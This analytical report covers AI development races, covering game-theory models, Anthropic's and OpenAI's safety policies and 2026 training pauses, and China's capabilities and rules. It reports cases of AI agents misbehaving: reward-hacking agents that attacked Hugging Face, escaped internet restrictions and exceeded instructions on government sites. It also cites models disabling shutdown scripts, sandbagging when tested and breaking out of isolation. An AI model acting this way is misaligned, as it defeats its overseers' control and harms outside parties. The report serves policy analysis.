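Adding teams usually raises the risk of disaster, because the top two are likely to be closer together. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 0.6 and enmity is 1, the average lead is 0.2 with two teams and 0.1 with five, so the average risk of disaster rises from 80% to 90%. But adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than cutting corners. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

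Armstrong and colleagues also found that information about the teams' capabilities can increase the danger. In the example with two teams, the risk is only 70% if neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team knows that a rival is just behind, it will cut its precautions to stay ahead. Without that information, it can't adjust its precautions to how close the race is.

This seems to conflict with *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, in which hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. The main difference is that Armstrong's teams choose their level of safety once, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can watch each other and respond. Knowing how capable a rival is may tempt a developer to neglect safety, but knowing whether the rival has slowed down lets the developer slow down in return and discourages both from racing in secret. A developer that wants restraint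 therefore has more reason to reveal its speed than its exact capabilities, though in practice it would be hard to reveal one without the other.

### How much one developer's restraint achieves

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three competing companies from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering until it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe if the companies race, compared with 69 months and a 6% risk if they follow a common rule that maximises their joint profits.

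The 75% is an assumption that Gan took, like the 18 months, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The model is more useful for comparing arrangements. If one company alone slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two slow only partly and the risk falls to 57%, which is 27% of the improvement the rule achieves. With two companies racing instead of three, the risk is 53%, and with four or five it is 81%. When Gan starts from a 25% risk instead of 75%, the common rule still reduces it to about 4%.

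The common rule is so strict that it leaves only 0.06% of the companies' computing power for capabilities research. If the rule could delay progress by at most a year, the risk would be 47%.

In this model, a racing company accepts another month's delay only if the month removes 33 times as much hazard as the common rule would require. Part of this gap arises because each company counts its own losses from a catastrophe but not its competitors'. Most of it comes from the prize for being ahead, since a company that delays alone gives its rivals a head start, whereas a common rule delays everyone equally. The size of the prize effect comes largely from Gan's assumption that racing companies put half their computing power into capability research, not from measurements of the industry.

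Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) also found in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* that as the number of firms grows, they spend less on safety and more on speed. Above a certain number, firms keep racing even though they expect success to leave them worse off. Dziuda explains why in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. A catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". An executive who warns of disaster, asks for regulation and keeps building may therefore be acting consistently.

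In the same model, a firm that credibly commits to caution leads its rivals to slow down. In Gan's model, the rivals' response depends on how much the prize is worth, and they may even speed up if one firm holds back only a little. One developer's example can therefore help, but neither model gives reason to think it can replace a rule for everyone.

### Rivals who are behind

Closer races can be safer, even though the closest races are the most dangerous in Armstrong's model. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. If the states are only moderately hostile, or one is far behind, the trailing state doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the trailing state is fairly capable, it gambles in order to win. Catching up then lowers the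 shared risk, because the trailing state no longer needs to gamble.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports a test of how people behave in such a race. The researchers paired participants, who repeatedly chose between a safe move, which advanced them one step, and an unsafe move, which advanced them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each unsafe move also raised a player's chance of a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

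The participants made unsafe moves about as often when the maximum was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. They were more likely to choose the unsafe move after their opponent had done so. They also tended to take more risks when they were behind, but this result was weaker and was statistically significant in only one of the two main analyses. The researchers looked for these patterns after their original hypotheses had failed, so another experiment should test them before anyone relies on them. People playing a short game may also behave differently from a company with a board and a safety team. Still, the results suggest that warnings about danger may do less to slow a competitor down than seeing its rival slow down.

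Making the technology safer may not help as much as expected either. *Safety Not Guaranteed* shows that safer technology can encourage states to deploy versions they would otherwise have thought too dangerous, which cancels some of the benefit or even reverses it. Gan found a milder effect. When every company has to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the racing companies also put more into capabilities. The risk still falls, from 75% to 54%, but far less than when a common rule limits speed.

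### Where the models may be wrong

Some precautions clearly don't slow a developer down, although Armstrong's model assumes that they all do. OpenAI had accidentally rewarded its agents for cheating before the attack on Hugging Face, and an agent that solves the task it was given is both safer and more useful than one that steals the answer. But three months of tests before a release do slow a developer down, even if the tests find nothing. Askell and colleagues make the weaker and more plausible assumption that some money spent on safety would have sped up development more if the company had spent it elsewhere. Under that assumption, a company will make the safety improvements that earn back their cost and still be tempted to skip the rest.

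The assumption of a single winner is more doubtful. Askell and colleagues point out that companies often do better by entering a market late, since they can learn from the first company's research and mistakes. AI companies may also keep overtaking one another, with no final winner. In Gan's model, halving the effect of speed on the prize reduces the risk from 75% to 49%, and removing that effect reduces it to 12%. If every company published its findings immediately, the risk would fall to 6%, the same as under the common rule, because nobody could get ahead and each company would bear all the danger that its own research added. In practice, companies publish late and keep much of their research private.

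Releasing first may even be a disadvantage. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) consider two companies that can release a system now or test it first. If their systems are similar, each may wait for the other to release first and reveal whether the technology is safe. Competition can then produce more caution than the companies would choose if they decided jointly. But when an early release wins enough customers, both may release too soon, sometimes only because each fears missing out. Choi and colleagues note that a company with better AI can use it to develop the next model faster. If AI systems do more of the research, a small lead could become permanent, and the assumption of a single winner would become more realistic.

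The models also differ in who suffers the disaster. In *To regulate or not* (2019), only the careless developer suffers a setback, so a careful developer has less reason to fear a careless rival and may even benefit from its failure. This reasonably describes a product that breaks and drives its customers away, but not human extinction. Many other harms fall mainly on outsiders, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. If a developer doesn't bear the consequences of such harm, it may be careless even without competitors, and an agreement among developers wouldn't necessarily help.

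### What weakens the pressure

Drug companies also gain by being first, but they rarely compete by skipping safety trials. Askell and colleagues think this is most likely because regulators, courts and customers penalize them for dangerous products. They expected all three to put less pressure on AI developers, because customers can't easily judge a complex system, regulators struggle to measure its risks, and much of the harm falls on people who never bought it.

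Liability can correct part of this. Choi and colleagues calculate how much of the damage a company should pay for so that its incentives match society's. If customers gain three dollars from a safe system for every dollar of profit, the company keeps only a quarter of the benefit, so it should pay for a quarter of the damage from an unsafe one. Making it pay for all the damage would lead it to hold back useful systems. This rule corrects the companies' joint incentives, but they may still release systems too early to get ahead of one another. Liability also works badly for the largest disasters, because a company can't pay more than it owns and nobody could sue after human extinction. To prevent those disasters, a penalty would have to apply to the risky behaviour before any disaster happened.

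Customers who pay for reliability can also make caution profitable. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models competing businesses that buy access to an AI model. One example is a travel agency whose chatbot gives customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Such mistakes cost the agency money, and competition generally leads the businesses to spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profits. The company that supplies the model may spend too little, because its customers receive part of the benefit. Tsoy deliberately leaves out catastrophes. Customers who will pay for accurate answers about refunds have little reason to pay extra for a model that is less likely to take over the company that built it.

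Customers can only reward caution if they can recognise it. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) includes a chance that people discover a developer's carelessness and stop using its products. In the first table, a 31% chance of losing everything this way would reduce the payoff from racing against a cautious company from 72 to just under 50. A company facing a cautious rival would then do better by being cautious too, as in the stag hunt. Outside tests and public reports of incidents could therefore reduce the pressure to race, even without new penalties, if customers cared about the findings.

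A large lead also gives a developer room to be careful. In Armstrong's example with enmity of 0.5, raising the lead from 0.2 to 0.5 would let the leader be completely safe. Reducing enmity has a similar effect, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest teams could do this by sharing discoveries or merging. But a developer that stops to do safety work uses up its lead. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the leader pauses only until safety research or its rival catches up, so a lead of a few months allows a pause of a few months at most. If the rival keeps its best models secret, the leader may not know it has already lost its lead.

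## What have AI companies done when caution was costly?

In September 2023, Anthropic published a safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, that required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models improved faster than its safety measures. PC Gamer quotes this wording in *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The duty to pause did not depend on what competitors were doing, so a company in a prisoner's dilemma would be unwise to promise it.

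A promise like this requires no sacrifice until a model becomes dangerous enough to trigger it. By 2026, models were reaching some of the triggers companies had set, and Anthropic and OpenAI had to decide how much they were willing to lose to keep their promises.

### How Anthropic's promise became conditional

The original policy tied each level of danger to a list of safeguards, and Anthropic soon began to revise it. In October 2024 it kept its commitment not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, but allowed itself six months between full rounds of testing instead of three. It had recently finished a round three days late. Anthropic (2026) admits this and a few other lapses on the policy's web page, and says they posed minimal risk. In the same revision, Anthropic stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as an automatic trigger for stronger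 safeguards. In May 2025 it removed all sophisticated insiders from the list of people its security had to keep out.

Anthropic had plausible reasons for these changes. It said, for example, that testing every three months had pushed its teams to test often instead of well. It also added triggers, including one for AI that could greatly speed up AI research. But several revisions made the policy easier to comply with, and an outsider can't easily tell whether a company is learning from experience or lowering its standards.

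Even after these revisions, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 barred the company from deploying or storing a model that had passed a danger threshold unless the required safeguards were in place. The larger change came in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. Anthropic now separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its reason, given in the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, is that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

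What remains of the promise to pause depends on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can argue strongly that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
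| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

"Highly capable" roughly means that AI could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or that automated research has doubled the rate of AI progress.

The table leaves out a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is the case people usually have in mind when they call one company's caution useless. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the pressure to cut precautions is also greatest in a close race. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the table leaves out, but it doesn't promise to.

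The conditional promise makes more sense if the companies are in a stag hunt. A company that publicly commits to matching its rivals' caution gives them a reason to be cautious, without risking being the only cautious one. But Anthropic needs to be confident about every relevant competitor before the promise takes effect, and it concedes that in many cases it won't have enough information to know which situation it is in.

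In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic insider who had pushed for the policy change defends it, arguing that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The writer says people were mistaken to believe that Anthropic had bound itself, but accepts that the company was responsible for that impression. GovAI, a research organisation, points out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company dropped its commitment to pause but did not weaken any safeguard already in place.

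Announcing the change in advance was more honest than breaking the promise in a crisis. But Anthropic says that the situation it fears, in which it would have to stop while careless rivals carried on, "has not yet arisen". It therefore withdrew the promise before keeping it had become a serious burden, so competitors have less reason to rely on its next promise.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

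OpenAI had already taken competition into account in its own rules. Its *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, sets two thresholds for dangerous abilities. OpenAI won't release a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For a model that reaches "Critical", it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

When OpenAI announced that version, it said that if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, say publicly that it was making an adjustment, and check that this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

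OpenAI's safeguards stay in force until it shows that a rival's behaviour justifies relaxing them, while Anthropic has a duty to delay only if it has good evidence about its rivals. If neither company can find out what its competitors are doing, OpenAI's rule is therefore stricter on paper. It is weaker in another respect, because a single careless competitor is enough to let OpenAI relax its safeguards, and OpenAI itself decides whether the conditions for doing so are met.

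The framework's first serious test came on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI decided that its unreleased model Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity. It confirmed this in *Path to Astra* on 1 September. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI tightened its safeguards and did not cite a rival as a reason to relax them.

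OpenAI also decided to replace much of the framework. Most of the text dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were theoretical, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and error for a reward). Ideally this would amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument of the kind that engineers make for aircraft and nuclear plants. OpenAI called that standard an "aspirational north star" and said it was still writing the rules. By November, it had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release.

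Companies also need people to apply their rules. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a dispute over a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists. Axios lists several senior people who had recently left, including the head of safety systems.

### The pauses of 2026

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) explains that OpenAI's framework had committed it to pausing development at the Critical threshold while it worked out further safeguards. OpenAI paused only some of its work. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while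 it tried smaller ones. Many other jobs involving Astra had to wait until they met stricter security rules, but some of Astra's training continued.

OpenAI's other stated reason was the attack on Hugging Face, so a promise only partly explains why it acted. Immediately after the attack, it had already stopped its most capable models from running code or using internet tools in its research systems, then worked through the affected jobs one at a time.

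OpenAI says that the new security work caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It says monitoring agents in training and tests takes about 20% as much computing power as running them. That overhead will last as long as the safeguards do, and it puts OpenAI at a disadvantage against any competitor that doesn't monitor its agents. OpenAI accepted this disadvantage without any assurance that others would do the same. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that the company also had to prepare for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI", according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

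Pausing also had some benefits for OpenAI. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if it hadn't paused. Only a few hundred people in the industry have the skills that matter most, so keeping them may be worth more than two weeks of model training.

A second, more complete halt followed in September. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the halt covered training, evaluation and tool-based use of the most capable models, after an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the halt hours after disclosing that, in separate incidents, its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government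 websites. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to have to pause again.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, dates this pause from 20 September to 1 October, so the pause began about five days before the public heard of it. Competitors who might have been willing to stop at the same time could not have known about it.

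### Did competitors slow down too?

Anthropic slowed some of its work over the summer, without announcing it at first. On 14 August it said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. OpenAI announced a pause four days later, and Axios described this as a reversal of the companies' usual roles.

On 1 September Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some work after the incidents in its own tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company halted outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, more briefly, its own. It also stopped using the riskier environments for several weeks when training those models with reinforcement learning. Most of this training had resumed by September, but some environments were still waiting for a manual review or better monitoring.

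Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and some product teams stopped developing new features. The transfers began in April, before the July incidents, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). Taking engineers off products hurts a company in a close market, because customers notice missing features sooner than they notice better security.

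Each company was responding mainly to its own agents' behaviour rather than matching the other's restraint, and Anthropic disclosed its pauses only after OpenAI had disclosed one. Nolan suggests that the two had begun competing to look more serious about safety, while trying not to slow down so much that they lost customers. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told her that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions.

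There is less sign that anyone joined OpenAI's September halt. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI later said the decision put it at a competitive disadvantage. It would have had little reason to say so if its main rivals had stopped too. President Trump told reporters that week that the US would not be "putting on brakes".

If the length of task that agents can do doubles every 3.6 months, a rival that kept working through an 11-day halt would gain about 7% in task length, and one that worked through both of OpenAI's pauses would gain about 17%. The actual advantage could be larger, since the largest run waited longer, or smaller, since the August pause covered only some of the work. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was again roughly level with Anthropic's best model on Epoch AI's index of capabilities. A frontier developer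 can evidently stop for a week or two without losing its position.

That weakens the claim that any caution at all would put a developer out of business, but it doesn't show whether a developer could survive a long pause alone. The common rule in Gan's model would add more than four years to development, and no frontier developer has paused alone for anything like that long.

The pauses also show how little the written commitments determined what the companies did. Anthropic paused some training even though it had withdrawn its promise to pause, and OpenAI only partly followed its rule for Critical models. But both companies had suffered a public, embarrassing failure. This offers some comfort to those who expect warnings to lead to correction, but no assurance about a danger that arrives without warning.

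### When the customer is the government

In its clearest refusal of 2026, Anthropic would not let the US military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. The Defense Department wanted to be able to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and in February it gave Anthropic a deadline to agree.

Amodei refused. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might use to sabotage American systems. Anthropic stood to lose a contract worth up to $200 million. The designation could cost it more, because military contractors would have to stop using Claude in their work for the department.

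OpenAI announced within hours that it had agreed to supply models for the department's classified networks. A rival thus seems to have taken work that a careful company had turned down, though Altman said that OpenAI's agreement included limits on the same two uses. After public criticism, OpenAI added more explicit wording about surveillance of Americans. Critics doubted that these limits were as strong as Anthropic's, since they relied on what existing law allowed.

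Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public stance. But in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation the government had made under a separate law.

Anthropic's refusal did not stop the military from getting frontier AI. It may have affected the terms OpenAI agreed to, because OpenAI had to negotiate while the public was watching those two issues. The refusal also earned Anthropic goodwill, and Claude briefly became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. The new customers may have made up for some of the lost business, although a company that sold mainly to the Pentagon could not have counted on that.

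Two differences may explain why Anthropic kept these limits but gave up its promise to pause. First, losing a government contract hurts, but falling behind in training could end the company's influence altogether. Second, a ban on a particular use does some good even if nobody else adopts it, since it at least keeps that company's own model out of that work. By Anthropic's reasoning, a pause that nobody else joins may do no good at all. The dispute is therefore better evidence that a company will give up revenue for its principles than that it will fall behind its rivals for them.

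### What investors made of a slowdown

The share offerings that Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing would have valued each company at more than a trillion dollars. Investors who pay that price expect years of rapid growth, so a company that wants to slow down has a reason not to say so until the sale is over.

OpenAI's decision to postpone its public offering is one of the more surprising items in the record. On the weekend of 12 September, Altman said that safety concerns would delay the offering, and the company would not go public that year while it continued its safety work, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Anthropic was still preparing its own offering then.

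The delay has more than one possible explanation, though the fall in AI stocks that followed the September calls for a slowdown came too late to be one. Two months after its own agents had attacked another company, OpenAI would have faced awkward questions from investors. A private company can also stop training for 11 days without explaining itself to public shareholders, so if OpenAI expected more pauses, as it said later that month, waiting would make them easier. The delay may have served both safety and OpenAI's own interests.

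The fall in share prices supports the view that investors punish talk of restraint, but one week of trading is weak evidence. Prices might recover if investors decided that a slowdown would be short or would apply to everyone. Martin describes a larger problem, which is that a serious slowdown would affect chip makers, builders and power companies as well as AI developers, because spending on AI could amount to as much as 2.5% of US output in 2027. Those businesses, and the politicians who answer to their workers, would have reason to oppose a slowdown even if every frontier developer wanted one.

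### Does caution spread?

Anthropic has long argued that competition can also produce a "race to the top", in which one developer shows that it can adopt a precaution and stay competitive, and rivals then copy the precaution to avoid looking reckless to customers, regulators and their own staff. If this works, a careful company does more good by staying at the frontier and setting an example than by dropping out.

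Safety frameworks are the best evidence that one developer's caution can spread to others. Anthropic says it published its first one partly as a model for others. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the evaluation group METR, documents capability thresholds like Anthropic's in the policies of nine developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. Such policies were not an industry practice before 2023.

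Governments also influenced companies' decisions to publish such frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised governments that they would do so, and laws followed. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a further framework to explain how its practices fit new requirements in California and the European Union. Anthropic's example may have influenced these laws by showing lawmakers what they could reasonably ask for, but even then the laws were much of the reason other companies followed.

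There were a few more cases in 2026. After OpenAI let METR investigate the July attack, Anthropic asked METR to review Anthropic's own incidents. Both companies built systems that watch agents as they work and can stop them. In September, Anthropic said it would give outside evaluators access like that of employees, with badges and company laptops. Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI responded remarkably fast for a bitter rival, though at that stage it had only made a promise.

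Precautions spread most easily when they take little time or money. A company can publish a framework or invite an evaluator without slowing down much, and Anthropic promises in its policy to make its best efforts to copy a rival's safeguard only when the cost is similar or lower. Monitoring is an exception, if 20% of the computing power is typical, but each company adopted it after its own agents had attacked someone, and neither seems to have done so because the other had.

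Looser rules can spread as well. OpenAI announced in April 2025 that it might relax its requirements because of a competitor, and ten months later Anthropic made its promise to pause depend on competitors too. There is no evidence that one decision caused the other, and both may reflect the same pressure. But companies find it easier to weaken or strengthen a commitment when a respected rival has already done the same.

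If competition were raising standards, independent ratings should show companies improving and the lowest-rated ones catching up. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has called for a ban on developing superintelligence, publishes the AI Safety Index. Its researchers collect public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire, which outside experts use to grade each company in six areas. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind received a C, and the other five companies were in the D range.

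Five months earlier, OpenAI had received a C, Google DeepMind a C− and Anthropic the same C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had since moved closer to Anthropic, the leader, as one would expect in a race to the top. But the institute had changed some of the questions between editions, and a company can raise its grade by disclosing more without becoming safer. The grades also predate the incidents, the pauses and Anthropic's new policy. In the area covering plans for keeping control of AI more capable than people, no company scored above a D in either edition. Companies are likely to have to give up the most to take precautions in this area, and none was doing well enough for the others to copy.

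## Would China match restraint by American developers?

If every American frontier developer slowed down, the strongest companies still working at full speed would be Chinese. How much that matters depends on how far behind they are, how quickly they could catch up, and whether they or their government would want to slow down too.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind American ones, according to *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026). Ahmed attributes this to American export controls, China's still immature chips and software, and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. If the length of task that agents can do doubles every 3.6 months, American agents with a nine-month lead could do tasks nearly six times as long as Chinese ones could. A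 Chinese agent could do about a day's work when an American one could do a week's.

Nobody can measure the lag exactly. American developers keep some of their strongest models to themselves, such as the research model behind most of the July attack, so comparing public models may understate the gap. Chinese companies also differ from one another. In its *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), the safety organisation Concordia AI compared the DeepSeek model with two Chinese competitors and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which was no longer OpenAI's best. Concordia AI rated the DeepSeek model's dangerous capabilities below those of both the best closed model and the best open-weight model in all five areas tested.

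China trails the United States by much more in chips than in models. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, makes fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and each is less powerful. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, multiply the two differences and find that Huawei's output provides roughly one twenty-fifth of the computing power of Nvidia's. They expect Huawei to improve a great deal by 2030 but not to catch up. Limited factory capacity is one obstacle. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, describe many Chinese designers competing for production at one manufacturer, SMIC.

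A commentator on the Chinese website Red Song Society, translated in Cowhig (2026) in *On US*, argues that America's lead over China in chips is shrinking in relative terms but growing in absolute terms. Both would be true if, for example, China's computing power grew from 1 unit to 4 while America's grew from 10 to 30. The ratio would fall from 10 to 7.5, but the difference would rise from 9 units to 26.

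Nvidia chips have also reached China despite export controls. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that these chips draw more than 1.5 gigawatts in total; *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) discusses the data. At about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and networking, that would be around a million chips. China's largest developers still relied mainly on Nvidia when the research group Epoch AI published *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*.

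*Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that a country with fewer chips can still train an excellent model if it puts enough of them in one place. It estimates that China had enough chips to match the largest American training runs of the time, which used about 100,000, but that a single frontier model might need millions by 2030. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* compares computing power to production lines, since a factory with fewer lines can still make one flagship product but not as many copies. Copies matter more once AI agents do research, because a company with ten times as many chips can run about ten times as many agents. A shortage of chips may therefore hold China back more in the next few years than it has so far.

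### What would a slowdown cost?

The size of the gap determines how long American developers could slow down before losing their lead. OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 lasted a total of 25 days, which is 9% of a nine-month lead but 27% of a three-month one. The Chinese journalist 刘 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that Anthropic has postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January to allow more time for safeguards. If every American developer did the same and Chinese developers didn't, the two-month delay would use up 22% of a nine-month lead. The common rule in Gan's model adds 51 months to development, more than five times the length of that lead.

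These calculations assume that Chinese developers would progress at the same speed whatever American developers did. That is partly wrong, because a Chinese company that trains on American models' answers has less to learn from when American companies stop releasing better models. It also can't easily speed up to exploit a pause if it is already using all the chips it can get. But nobody knows how much of China's progress depends on American models, and Chinese researchers clearly make advances of their own.

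Ordinary precautions would slow developers far less than a pause would. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety rules would affect the race so little that it isn't clear which country they would help. OpenAI's monitoring of its agents is one of the more burdensome precautions, but its 20% overhead is small compared with a 25-fold difference in chip production. The blog's argument is convincing for testing and monitoring, but it doesn't apply to a slowdown of several years.

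China is also rarely the nearest competitor. OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models were about level in November, so an American company that paused alone for two months would fall behind another American company long before a Chinese one caught up. The Chinese lag is decisive only if the American developers slow down together.

### Open weights shorten the warning

Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and alter them. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* notes that developers around the world use Alibaba's Qwen models. Besides its bearing on who is winning, the lag therefore also affects how soon people anywhere can obtain and alter more capable models.

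Suppose an American developer trains a model that can find unknown security flaws, restricts access to it, and uses it to help software makers fix their products. If a Chinese company publishes the weights of an equally capable model nine months later, the software makers have had nine months to prepare. If American developers slow down and build their model four months later, while Chinese developers keep to the same schedule, the software makers have only five months. A slowdown by one side can therefore leave defenders less time, even if it gives safety researchers more.

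A company that sells access to a model can filter requests, cut off a customer or withdraw the model. It loses all of these powers when it publishes the weights. Hall (2026), in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, cites Chinese open-weight models as evidence of the limits of any safeguard that depends on the developer. In Concordia AI's tests, a model's safety scores fell by about 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the kind of risk, when attackers adapted their prompts to get round its refusals. External filters improved its resistance by 18 to 47 points, but a person who downloads the weights doesn't get those filters.

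Open models also have advantages. Chinese developers point out that security teams can inspect them and adapt them for defence, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), and Hugging Face's engineers used one in July when OpenAI's safeguards blocked their work. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper for the US Congress, argues that free models also help Chinese factories, logistics networks and robot makers adopt AI cheaply, which generates data from real use. Asking Chinese companies to stop publishing their best models would therefore mean asking them to give up part of their industrial strategy.

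### What Chinese law requires

China's binding rules apply mainly to AI services for the public. Under its 2023 measures on generative AI, a company that offers a chatbot must prevent it from producing forbidden content, such as calls to overthrow the socialist system. If the service could influence public opinion, the company must also assess its security and register it with the authorities. ChinAI's *Abandoned?* cites an analysis of 3,739 generative AI tools in the official registry.

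The 2023 measures were written to control what chatbots tell people, and they exempt companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public. They therefore offer little protection against agents that escape before release. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal tests, and the measures would not have covered a Chinese developer running the same tests.

Regulators have added other binding rules. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) praised China's requirements for labelling AI-generated content and reporting incidents, although no Chinese company was among their top three. A newer regulation on AI companions, chatbots that people use for emotional support, prohibits virtual partners for minors and requires parental consent for users under 14, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI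 agent threats*. The University of Cologne's *Regulation of AI* reports that companies must assess a service's security when they launch it, when they make major technical changes, and when it passes a million registered users or 100,000 monthly ones. The Chinese state can evidently require tests before a launch when it considers a danger urgent, but it has not yet done so for loss of control.

### What Chinese guidance recommends

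Chinese officials discuss loss of control much more openly in guidance, which companies have no legal duty to follow. The most important example is TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, wrote the framework under the direction of China's internet regulator. Earlier versions appeared in 2024 and 2025.

TC260 writes in the new version's preface that AI already tends to accelerate its own development, with models improving themselves, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction will go beyond human control. A separate box describes models that altered or disabled a script meant to shut them down, deliberately performed worse when they recognised a test, and broke out of isolation into real outside systems to get a better test score. The last case closely matches the July attack, though TC260 names no company.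 The framework also includes an appendix on managing the risks of agents and a principle that AI must always remain under human control.

These are almost the same worries that American safety researchers have. But TC260 also calls AI innovation the "first priority" and asks regulators to tolerate mistakes by developers of new technology. It doesn't ask anyone to slow down in its statement of principles. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. Someone with that view would recommend better controls on AI rather than slower development.

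More guidance is coming. AI Safety in China describes a standards body's 90-page report, which lists 11 threats from agents and proposes eight new standards. CAICT, a state-linked research institute, has also invited Chinese companies to register for its first safety assessments of 2026, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

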